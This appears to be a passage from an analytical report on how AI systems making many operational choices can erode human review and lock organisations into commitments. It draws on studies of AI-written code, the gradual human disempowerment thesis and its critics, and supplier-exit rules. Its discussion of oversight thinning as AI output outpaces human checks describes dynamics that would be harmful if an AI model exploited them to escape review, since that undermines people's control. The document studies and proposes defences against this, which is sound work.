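Intel's leaders delayed even though they knew the company's sales and losses. They had an explanation for the bad figures that did not require giving up the memory business. However, the case is a poor guide to how much such a delay can hurt a firm. Japanese firms won the memory market with better and cheaper chips, but Intel's middle managers had been drifting toward microprocessors, and the company went on to prosper with them.

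### The argument about AI

At Intel, people decided which chips the factories made. The argument that AI could close off options unnoticed has four premises:

1. AI systems make many of an organisation's operational choices.
2. These choices accumulate into commitments, which make other courses slower or more expensive.
3. People review too few of the choices to see the pattern they form.
4. Undoing the commitments takes a long time.

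Together these premises imply that an organisation can lose a strategic option before anyone in charge has considered giving it up. The last two matter in combination, because an option is lost when the time it takes to notice the problem plus the time it takes to change exceeds the time available. Suppose an investor will wait twelve months for the permit office. If the council needs eight months to notice the problem and the office needs six to rebuild its skills, the investor leaves, although either delay alone would have been short enough. If AI reduces the rebuilding to two months, the office is ready two months before the deadline. Someone can therefore accept the first three premises and still reject the conclusion.

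### How much do AI systems decide?

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Companies were reporting on their own plans and projects, and one that is scaling agents may be using them to draft emails. The figure is therefore better evidence of how quickly agents are spreading than of how many choices they make. The share of companies reporting any effect on their earnings stayed at 37%, which suggests that many of the projects had not yet changed much.

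Anthropic's figure is closer to the question but comes from an unusual company. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and Anthropic sells the system they were rating. Even if the estimate is right, we shouldn't expect the same share at a bank or a tax office.

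The best measurements come from outside researchers with access to a company's records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally check before accepting. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, as the share the company labelled as written by AI rose from almost nothing to about 90%.

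Output per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues attribute only part of this increase to AI, estimating a gain of about 1.5 times by comparing each developer with colleagues in the same month. The gain grew as people used the tools longer. The size of the effect remains uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The company also paid for unlimited AI use, and the researchers consider their results closer to an upper limit than to an average.

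AI systems were therefore writing most of the changes at this company, but the study does not show how often they also decided that the program needed a change.

### Which choices become commitments?

A firm can make many operational choices without making many commitments, because most choices have little lasting effect. An AI system that answers a thousand customers today can answer them differently tomorrow. A choice becomes a commitment when later choices build on it, as when other programs come to rely on a data format or a designer plans a product around one supplier's part.

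In software, later choices often do build on earlier ones. Between 2024 and 2026 the company's code grew from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines, all of which people or AI systems have to maintain. AI's contribution to that growth is unclear, because the period began before most developers there used AI.

The gains were also uneven. Adopting AI raised a developer's output by about 44% in repositories (collections of code) created since 2022. In older repositories the estimated gain was 12%, too small to distinguish from chance. A manager who assigns people where they achieve most would gradually move them away from the old part of the product, which dates from 2012. After some years, few people at the company might understand it, even though no one had proposed this. He et al. do not report that this happened, and the newer repositories also use more modern technology, which may explain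 part of the difference in gains.

An AI system that adjusts to its own results can also produce the hot-stove effect by itself. In the permit office example, suppose the system gives the new method 1,000 further trials after a good start but still only one after a bad start. The average error grows from −0.14 to −0.19, because the additional trials correct only the impressions that were too favourable. If the system also gives the method 100 trials after a bad start, the error shrinks to about −0.005. A fast operation can run those 100 trials much more easily than a team of clerks can, but whether it does depends on the goal its designers set.

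### How much do people still check?

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. When people did review, they also commented less often. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half.

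Percentages hide some of what happened. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 there were about 310 a year later:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | about 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who commented | 39 | about 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | about 99 |

People at this company were reviewing more than twice as many changes as before, and nine times as many changes got no human review.

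Review rates are lower in open-source software, whose code anyone can read. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents in popular projects had no recorded review, though maintainers may have looked at some without commenting. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by people together with AI closed without an explicit review. Those from contributors who knew the code least went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. The pattern was reversed for work that people did alone.

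*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports review rates for pull requests in the public repositories of 224 organisations that develop AI. The rate was a steady 80% for pull requests without signs of AI and typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted ones. Weighting the results by contributor removes this gap, so a few very productive people may account for it. The rate fell lowest among "fleet operators", presumably developers who run many agents at once, to below 30%. But their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before signs of AI appeared in the data, so some of them evidently already worked without much review.

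People can see the pattern by reviewing a random sample of choices. A sample of 400 estimates a share, such as the proportion of cases that an AI system sends to one supplier, to within about 5 percentage points, whether the system made 4,000 choices or 4 million. As the number of choices grows, a company could let its review rate fall to 1% and still detect a drift.

In ordinary review, by contrast, reviewers take items as they arrive and check whether each one is correct. Somebody who checked 400 decisions at the permit office this way would find 400 properly approved house extensions. The software company's reassuring figures have the same limitation. The proportion of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and fixes did not become noticeably more common after AI-written changes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but it doesn't show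 whether thousands of acceptable changes are together moving the product in a direction its managers would not have chosen.

Another drawback of speed is that more choices accumulate while reviewers collect their sample. Reviewers who check 20 random choices a day need 20 working days to reach 400. In that time, an office that handles 50 cases a day makes 1,000 choices, and an AI-run operation that handles 1,000 a day makes 20,000.

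The fourth premise varies most from case to case. The Bun toolkit changed its programming language in eleven days, and the Pentagon needed a little over seven months to remove Claude. He and colleagues counted reversals of single changes, which are easiest soon after a change and become harder once other changes depend on it. They did not measure how long their company would take to return to an earlier way of working.

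### Would better records give the pattern away?

AI systems can leave much fuller records than people do, which is a good reason to doubt that strategists must notice late. Nobody in the permit office wrote down why clerks opened the quick files first, and most of the clerks probably never thought about it. An AI system doing the same work would normally record which file it opened, when, and what it did next. A manager or an AI system could use those records to count how often industrial applications went to the back of the queue, and the manager could see the habit in its first month.

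The study of the software company is evidence for this. Outside researchers used the company's logs to reconstruct more than two years of its work, including the share of approvals made without a comment. Doing the same for 802 people who worked on paper would have taken years, if it had been possible at all. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) adds that such records can show the outcomes of AI-written changes and some of the stated reasons for accepting or rejecting them.

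But somebody has to ask the question. The company had promised to double the number of accepted pull requests per engineer, and that number rose but didn't reflect any of the change in review. Moody's and Intel also had plenty of figures. More data wouldn't have helped any of the three companies much unless it led their managers to ask a different question.

Records also cover only what an organisation did. The log of an AI-run permit office would show how the office treated every application, but would contain nothing about investors who never applied. A complete memory could even strengthen the hot-stove effect. Denrell and March found that this bias is weaker when an organisation adapts slowly or recalls its experience less reliably, because it then gives rejected options another chance. But forgetting also leads an organisation to waste more time on options that really are bad. A record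 that included the number of trials behind each rejection could work better than either complete memory or forgetting, because people could see which rejected options deserved a second look.

### Do all four premises hold anywhere?

The software company comes closest on the first three. AI wrote about 90% of the changes by the end, the code that later work depends on kept growing, and human review thinned out. But the researchers did not ask which strategic options the company had, so they cannot show that it lost one. How slowly the company could reverse course is also unknown.

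The Pentagon took a long time to remove Claude, but it saw its dependence clearly as soon as it considered losing access. Moody's noticed too late, but people voted on its grades, and its statistical models were very different from the AI agents of 2026. None of these three cases shows all four premises holding at once.

A convincing case would need evidence that the organisation once had a particular option, that choices made by AI systems closed it, that managers found out only afterwards, and that they could not reopen it in time. Each of these is hard to document. Organisations seldom keep a list of their options, and because of the hot-stove effect they stop collecting evidence on the ones they neglect. The record is also short, since the company in the study had been using AI heavily for less than a year when the data ended. A lack of known cases in 2026 would therefore be weak evidence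 against the argument.

### The same argument about a whole society

A firm that closes an option usually has competitors that kept it open. When Intel left the memory market, computer makers could still buy memory chips from Japan. If every firm gave up the same skill at once, there would be no supplier to buy from and nobody with the skill to hire.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They describe how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government in small steps, without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or any AI system trying to seize power. They think this loss could become permanent and even lead to human extinction.

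The argument begins with the reasons why economies and states serve people fairly well now. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Economies and states also need people. About 60% of American national income goes to pay for work, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A company that depends on workers and customers has to give them some of what they want, even if it doesn't care about them. If AI does the work instead, that dependence weakens. Deliberate steering weakens too, because a strike achieves little and people have less money to spend. A state funded by taxes on AI companies' profits would also have less reason to represent its citizens.

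Competition makes it hard for any one firm to insist on strict human oversight of AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that do so to lose business to firms that do not. They also expect firms and individuals to stop investing in a skill once they believe AI will soon take it over, which leaves fewer people with the skill and makes AI more necessary. This is an adaptive expectation effect across a whole economy.

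They consider the objection that people would notice and stop the process, and answer that this may not happen, mainly because the institutions that ought to correct it are changing too. Governments could protect jobs, for example, but companies that gain from replacing workers would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. Prosperity could also disguise the change, because people might become richer every year while having a smaller say in what the economy produces.

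Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives, and some of the figures they cite have not yet changed. They note that labour's share of American income has been stable at around 60% for more than a century. A lasting fall in that share would be one of the clearer signs that they are right, but it would come late.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. In real societies, people interpret what is happening to them, organise and push back, which changes how a technology spreads. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI, demanding rules to protect their work. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to take different paths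 because their institutions differ, which makes a single worldwide slide less likely.

His main idea is that people may react to powerful AI before it exists. If enough of them believe it is coming, their protests, laws and investments could redirect its development. He calls this break in social life the "social singularity". Warning people about gradual disempowerment could then help prevent it.

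The criticism is strong, because a forecast that leaves out resistance will usually overstate how smoothly things go. But it is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss attempts to resist through the state and public opinion and expect them to fail. Jedlička's examples do not settle which side is right. He accepts that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, and that a failed revolt can strengthen whatever it opposed. He also says his framework is not a complete predictive model, so it widens the range of futures to consider without showing which is likely.

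Resistance also depends on people feeling a loss. Workers who lose their jobs know it at once and can protest, as the union at Commonwealth Bank of Australia did. People rarely object when an organisation loses an option. The investor who built elsewhere, for example, will not campaign for more engineers at the permit office. Jedlička's objection is therefore stronger against a slide in which millions lose their income than against the unnoticed narrowing of one organisation's choices.

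Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before sudden unrest interrupts them. He adds that some risks become clear only once a technology is deeply entrenched, as happened with fossil fuels and climate change.

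## What keeps alternatives available, and what does it cost?

An organisation that never committed itself to anything would lose no options, but it would also have no practised staff, no loyal dealers and probably few customers. Intel's and Polaroid's commitments were very profitable for years before they became obstacles. Any measure that keeps an alternative open has to be worth what the organisation gives up for it.

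### The case for commitment

The economist Pankaj Ghemawat argued in his 1991 book *Commitment* that lasting advantage requires investments that are hard to reverse. If a firm can easily undo a decision, its rivals can usually copy it just as easily. A factory, a research programme or ten years spent on one kind of customer is harder to match. Commitment also reassures partners. Computer makers could plan their machines around Intel's chips because they did not expect Intel to stop making chips for personal computers.

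Michael Hannan and John Freeman, who developed the theory of structural inertia, argued in 1984 that customers and regulators favour organisations that are reliable and can account for their actions, even if these qualities make them slow to change. Reorganising is also risky, because the new routines are at first as untested as a new firm's. The American tax commissioner was weighing this kind of risk when postponing a new processing engine until after the filing season.

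Inertia may even help an organisation adapt. Yi, Knudsen and Becker (2016), in *Inertia in Routines*, modelled an organisation as a set of routines that depend on each other. When some routines change slowly, the organisation makes its changes in a different order, which sometimes works better. Suppose new software helps the invented permit office only after the clerks are trained. An office that can change everything at once might install the software first, get worse results and abandon it. An office with a year left on its old software contract might train the clerks first and then succeed with the software. The model shows that this can happen but doesn't estimate how often it does.

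An organisation can therefore let most alternatives go. The ones worth keeping are those it is fairly likely to need and could not rebuild in time.

### Breaking a path that has already formed

Sydow and colleagues count a path as broken once the organisation again has at least one alternative better than its present course. An inferior alternative does not count, because nobody would have reason to choose it. They also see a puzzle in how a locked-in organisation breaks its path, because people who have lost the power to choose cannot simply choose to leave. Somebody has to step back from the daily work, or come from outside it, and find out what keeps the pattern going.

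Assumption surfacing is one technique, in which people state what they take for granted and then argue about it. Polaroid's managers, for example, might have written down that profits come from film and then listed what would make that false. Feelings can get in the way, as when Intel's top managers were attached to the memory business, so Sydow and colleagues think some organisations need methods closer to therapy.

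The strangest of these is the paradoxical intervention, in which an adviser asks people to do more of what they should stop doing. In the permit office, the adviser might tell clerks to refuse every industrial application openly and in writing. If the clerks object, they have begun to change, and if they obey, they are no longer resisting advice. Sydow and colleagues explain this logic but report no trial of it, and in some offices the clerks would presumably just refuse the applications.

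The remedy also depends on which mechanism formed the path. If it was learning effects, people's skill doesn't carry over to the new method, so somebody has to subsidise the new method until it catches up with the old one. Overcoming coordination effects takes less money but more certainty, because people will follow a new rule only if they expect others to do the same. People couldn't be certain of that with the Pentagon's ban on Claude as long as a settlement with Anthropic seemed possible.

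Sydow and colleagues expect orders alone to usually fail, much as formal rules lost their influence in the simulation described earlier. Paths can also dissolve by accident, through a crisis or new employees who never fully adopt the old ways. But the organisation cannot plan on this, and it may go bankrupt first.

### Practising the alternative early

An organisation can also pay the subsidy in instalments, before it has to switch. Suppose the organisation in the learning-curve example gives one case in twenty to method B, which starts out dearer than A but improves faster. After 1,000 cases it compares with an organisation that used only A as follows:

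| | Only A | One case in twenty to B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of B so far | 0 | 50 |
| Extra cost of that practice | 0 | 93 |
| Further uses before B matches A | 107 | 54 |
| Extra cost during the switch | 105 | 11 |

The two organisations pay almost the same in total, 105 and 104, because B requires the same amount of learning whenever it happens. Early practice halves the length of the switch, which matters if a deadline is close. But early practice also adds about 6% to the cost of the first 1,000 cases, and the organisation loses that money if B turns out to be no better.

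Practice also gives managers information they could not otherwise get. B's fiftieth use costs 1.60, while A's fiftieth cost 2.84. A manager who compares the two methods at the same stage of practice would see that B is better long before a case costs less with B than with A.

This works only when there are enough cases to share. If the permit office set aside one industrial application in twenty for practice, it would have one practice case every two years. It could have clerks work through old applications instead, or lend a clerk to a city that handles more industrial applications.

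Development projects that deliberately depart from a firm's core capability, which Leonard saw as part of the remedy, are a larger-scale way to keep options open, but the evidence that they work is mixed. Polaroid's digital camera was such a project, and it reached the market years after the prototype. Separate units worked better for newspapers, probably because the people running them could also decide how to make money. A firm that funds such a project without giving anyone the authority to sell the result pays to develop the skill but may still not have a usable option.

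### Making an AI model replaceable

When the alternative is another AI model, a company has to find out whether the new one will do the same work from the same instructions, and often it won't. In IT Brew's *AI agents are making vendor switching messier*, Mike Gualtieri of the research firm Forrester gives the example of a pricing agent that interprets its prompt differently under a new model, lowers a price and sells 10,000 items at the lower price.

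The software company 6sense guards against such surprises with a bank of tests that evaluates each new agent in seven areas. Engineers run the same tests on a new model and switch only if it passes. Kimberly Bloomston, the company's chief product and technology officer, said the bank turns changing a model "from a leap of faith into a regression test", a check that whatever worked before still works.

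A bank of tests is better at catching common errors than rare ones. A new model that passes all 300 tests could still have an error rate as high as 1%, because a model that fails one case in a hundred has about a 5% chance of passing 300 in a row. At that rate, an agent that sets 1,000 prices a day would get about ten wrong each day. To rule out an error rate above one in a thousand with the same confidence, the company would need about 3,000 tests that resemble its real work.

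Bun's move to Rust is the best evidence that tests make replacement possible. But Bun is an ordinary program, which should give the same output each time. For AI agents, the only evidence is what practitioners like Bloomston report, and she gives no figures on how long her company takes to change models.

Tests can also favour the model a company already has. If engineers build the expected answers from the current model's output, a new model that answers equally well in a different way will fail. Bloomston lists evaluation history among the hardest things to move, along with fine-tuned models, prompts fitted to one model's quirks, and embeddings, the numerical codes that let software search text by meaning. 6sense keeps these to a minimum. Gualtieri similarly recommends short, precise prompts and splitting one complicated agent into several simple ones. A company that avoids tuning its system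 to the current model gives up some of the performance it could get from that model today.

A company with a second supplier can switch if it loses the first. Suppose that keeping one ready costs £60,000 a year in fees and testing, and cuts the interruption from ten weeks to two. If each lost week costs £50,000, the arrangement saves £400,000 when the company needs it, so it pays only if the yearly chance of losing the first supplier is above 15%. A company with a reliable supplier could reasonably do without a second. Companies will be tempted to skip the testing, but the Pentagon spent months on it when it replaced Claude, and a second contract that nobody has tested may not give the company a usable alternative.

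Avoiding one supplier can mean relying on another. Emmanuel Frenehard, chief digital officer of the drug company Sanofi, told IT Brew that he held back from early AI licences because he did not want contracts that would absorb the company's data. Sanofi instead built its own system, Concierge, with the data company Snowflake and a start-up that Snowflake backs. Frenehard wants 80% of the company's IT requests to go through it within two years. If that works, Sanofi will control its data better, but leaving Concierge will be a large project.

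Many companies could not plan a change of supplier because they do not know what they would have to move. Kjell Carlsson, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said that some are building thousands of AI agents, and that starting one is cheap partly because suppliers subsidise their use. Keeping an up-to-date list of agents, with the model and data each one uses, takes little more than somebody's time. Carlsson also advises companies to avoid long contracts and to negotiate exit terms before signing.

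### Working without AI on purpose

None of this helps if the organisation has to do the work without any AI. It would then need people who can still do the work, and they need practice to stay able. Benkard's model of forgetting at Lockheed gives a rough idea of how much. In that model, steady practice maintains experience equal to 25 months' work. Four cases a month would preserve the experience of 100 cases, at which method B costs about 1.12. One case a month would preserve 25, and B would cost 2.29. Four cases a month is little work for an office that handles thousands. Lockheed lost experience unusually fast, so most organisations could probably practise less.

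Doing some work without AI may not be enough to preserve people's skills. The Polish doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI after it arrived, yet they found adenomas in fewer of those than before. If AI caused the fall, frequent work without it did not prevent it, so a firm can't assume a skill is safe just because people spend many hours practicing it. It seems more promising to check people's results without AI and tell them what they missed. Practice should also include diagnosing unfamiliar problems, the part of manual flying that gave airline pilots more trouble.

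No published trial seems to have tested whether regular work without AI preserves skill. The time this would take is easier to estimate. According to figures from Palantir's Shyam Sankar, planning a strike by hand takes about four hours, so an army that planned 50 this way each month would spend 200 hours, a little more than one full-time post. That would keep a few planners in practice, but not the large staff that the old method needed.

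### What the rules require

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms in the EU since January 2025, requires them to have an exit strategy for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. They must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting their business, breaking other rules or harming their clients. They must document the plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. They must also identify an alternative, which can be another supplier or their own staff.

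The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to let customers leave. As adopted in 2023, it allows a provider to demand at most two months' notice. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. From January 2027, providers may not charge for switching. These rules remove a fee and some delay, but a customer that has moved its data still has to make its prompts and software work with another model.

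In the United States, the main rules cover what the federal government buys. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB), requires agencies to address lock-in in their AI contracts where applicable. The terms can include knowledge transfer to the agency, portable data and models, transparent pricing, and rights to code produced under the contract. Contracts must also let the agency test the system regularly, for example every quarter. An agency that runs its own tests must choose the data itself, and the supplier should have no access to that data, so that it cannot tune the system to the test.

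The memorandum recommends but does not require that agencies, where practicable, set criteria for retiring an AI system, such as a change in cost, needs or performance. It also suggests favouring suppliers that neither offer bulk discounts nor require minimum spending, since these terms encourage an agency to buy everything from one firm. An agency that follows this advice may pay higher prices. The memorandum exempts national security systems, which almost certainly include the classified networks on which the Pentagon ran Claude.

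OMB's later guidance on "unbiased" AI applies alongside the earlier memoranda, according to Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. A contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies, matters more for lock-in. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the clause took effect on 19 October 2026 for new GSA solicitations that involve large language models and government data, and that officials may add it to existing contracts.

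Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) describes a clause that requires contractors to support the export of government data in open or standard formats and bars restrictions that materially impair a move to another service. Contractors must also give 30 days' written notice before adding or replacing a model. If the model's developer is retiring the old one, they need only pass on the news within five business days and make their best efforts to provide the successor. Thirty days' notice helps, but more than a third of the companies that had replaced a model in VentureBeat's survey needed over a month.

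The clause may also make it harder to return to a former supplier. When the contract ends, the contractor must delete the government's data and custom developments, including fine-tuned models and backups, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise. This protects secrets, but an agency that later returned would have to start again. An agency that expects a ban or dispute to be temporary would need to secure its own copies before the deletion, though a fine-tuned model may be of little use without the supplier's underlying model.

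The government may suspend use of a model at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. If it terminates a contract because of the contractor's failure, the contractor owes at most 25% of the order's value toward the cost of decommissioning. On a $4 million order, if decommissioning cost $1.5 million, the contractor would pay $1 million and the agency would pay the remaining $500,000.

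The clause overrides a contractor's conflicting terms of service, as the law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. But it may change, because GSA issued it as a departure from its regulations and formal rulemaking is still to come. It was only days old when these descriptions appeared, so no agency could yet have used it to leave a supplier. The European laws have been in force longer, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of firms that tested their exit plans with firms that did not.

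### Setting a date to decide again

An organisation has to make a decision when a contract ends, but by then it may have no time to prepare an alternative. It can avoid this by setting a review date early enough to act on the result. If replacing a supplier takes eight months and its contract ends in December, a review in October is too late, while one in February leaves about two months to spare.

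The review needs to include options that the organisation once rejected, because the hot-stove effect leaves it with a poor opinion of some good ones. A few new trials, chosen in advance and continued regardless of the first result, would partly correct this bias, but they would also waste some effort on ideas that really were bad. Reviews also cause some hesitation, because people who expect a choice to be reopened soon will put less effort into making it work, which is the converse of Ghemawat's point. For most commitments, a review every three years is probably better than one every three months, though the pace of AI may justify reviewing the choice of model more often.

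### Signs that an option is closing

The most useful sign of whether an alternative is still available is how long a switch would take, measured more than once. Suppose a company finds in January that it would need 10 weeks to replace its AI supplier, and in July that it would need 14. Its contract guarantees 26 weeks' notice. If the switching time keeps growing by four weeks every half-year, it will reach 26 weeks eighteen months after July, but if it keeps growing by 40%, it will exceed 26 weeks within a year.

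The estimate should come from a trial, such as moving one small workflow to the other supplier and timing it, because guesses can be far too high or too low. The Pentagon reported removing Claude sooner than a contractor's forecast had implied, while companies that assume a newer model will simply work underestimate the effort.

The deadline can also change, for example when the permit office's next investor is less patient than the last. Anyone measuring the switch should therefore ask customers, suppliers and regulators how long they would wait.

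Some warning signs appear before switching starts to take longer. One is growth in the number of other systems that take their data from the current one, which made the American tax file so hard to replace. Another is a drop in the number of employees who have done the work without AI in the past year, or a rise in the share of them who will soon retire. A third is an alternative that used to pass the company's tests but now fails because the tests assume some feature of the current model.

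The permit office would have to look outside its own files. It could record every phone enquiry about an industrial site, including those that never led to an application, and call the investor six months later to ask where he built.
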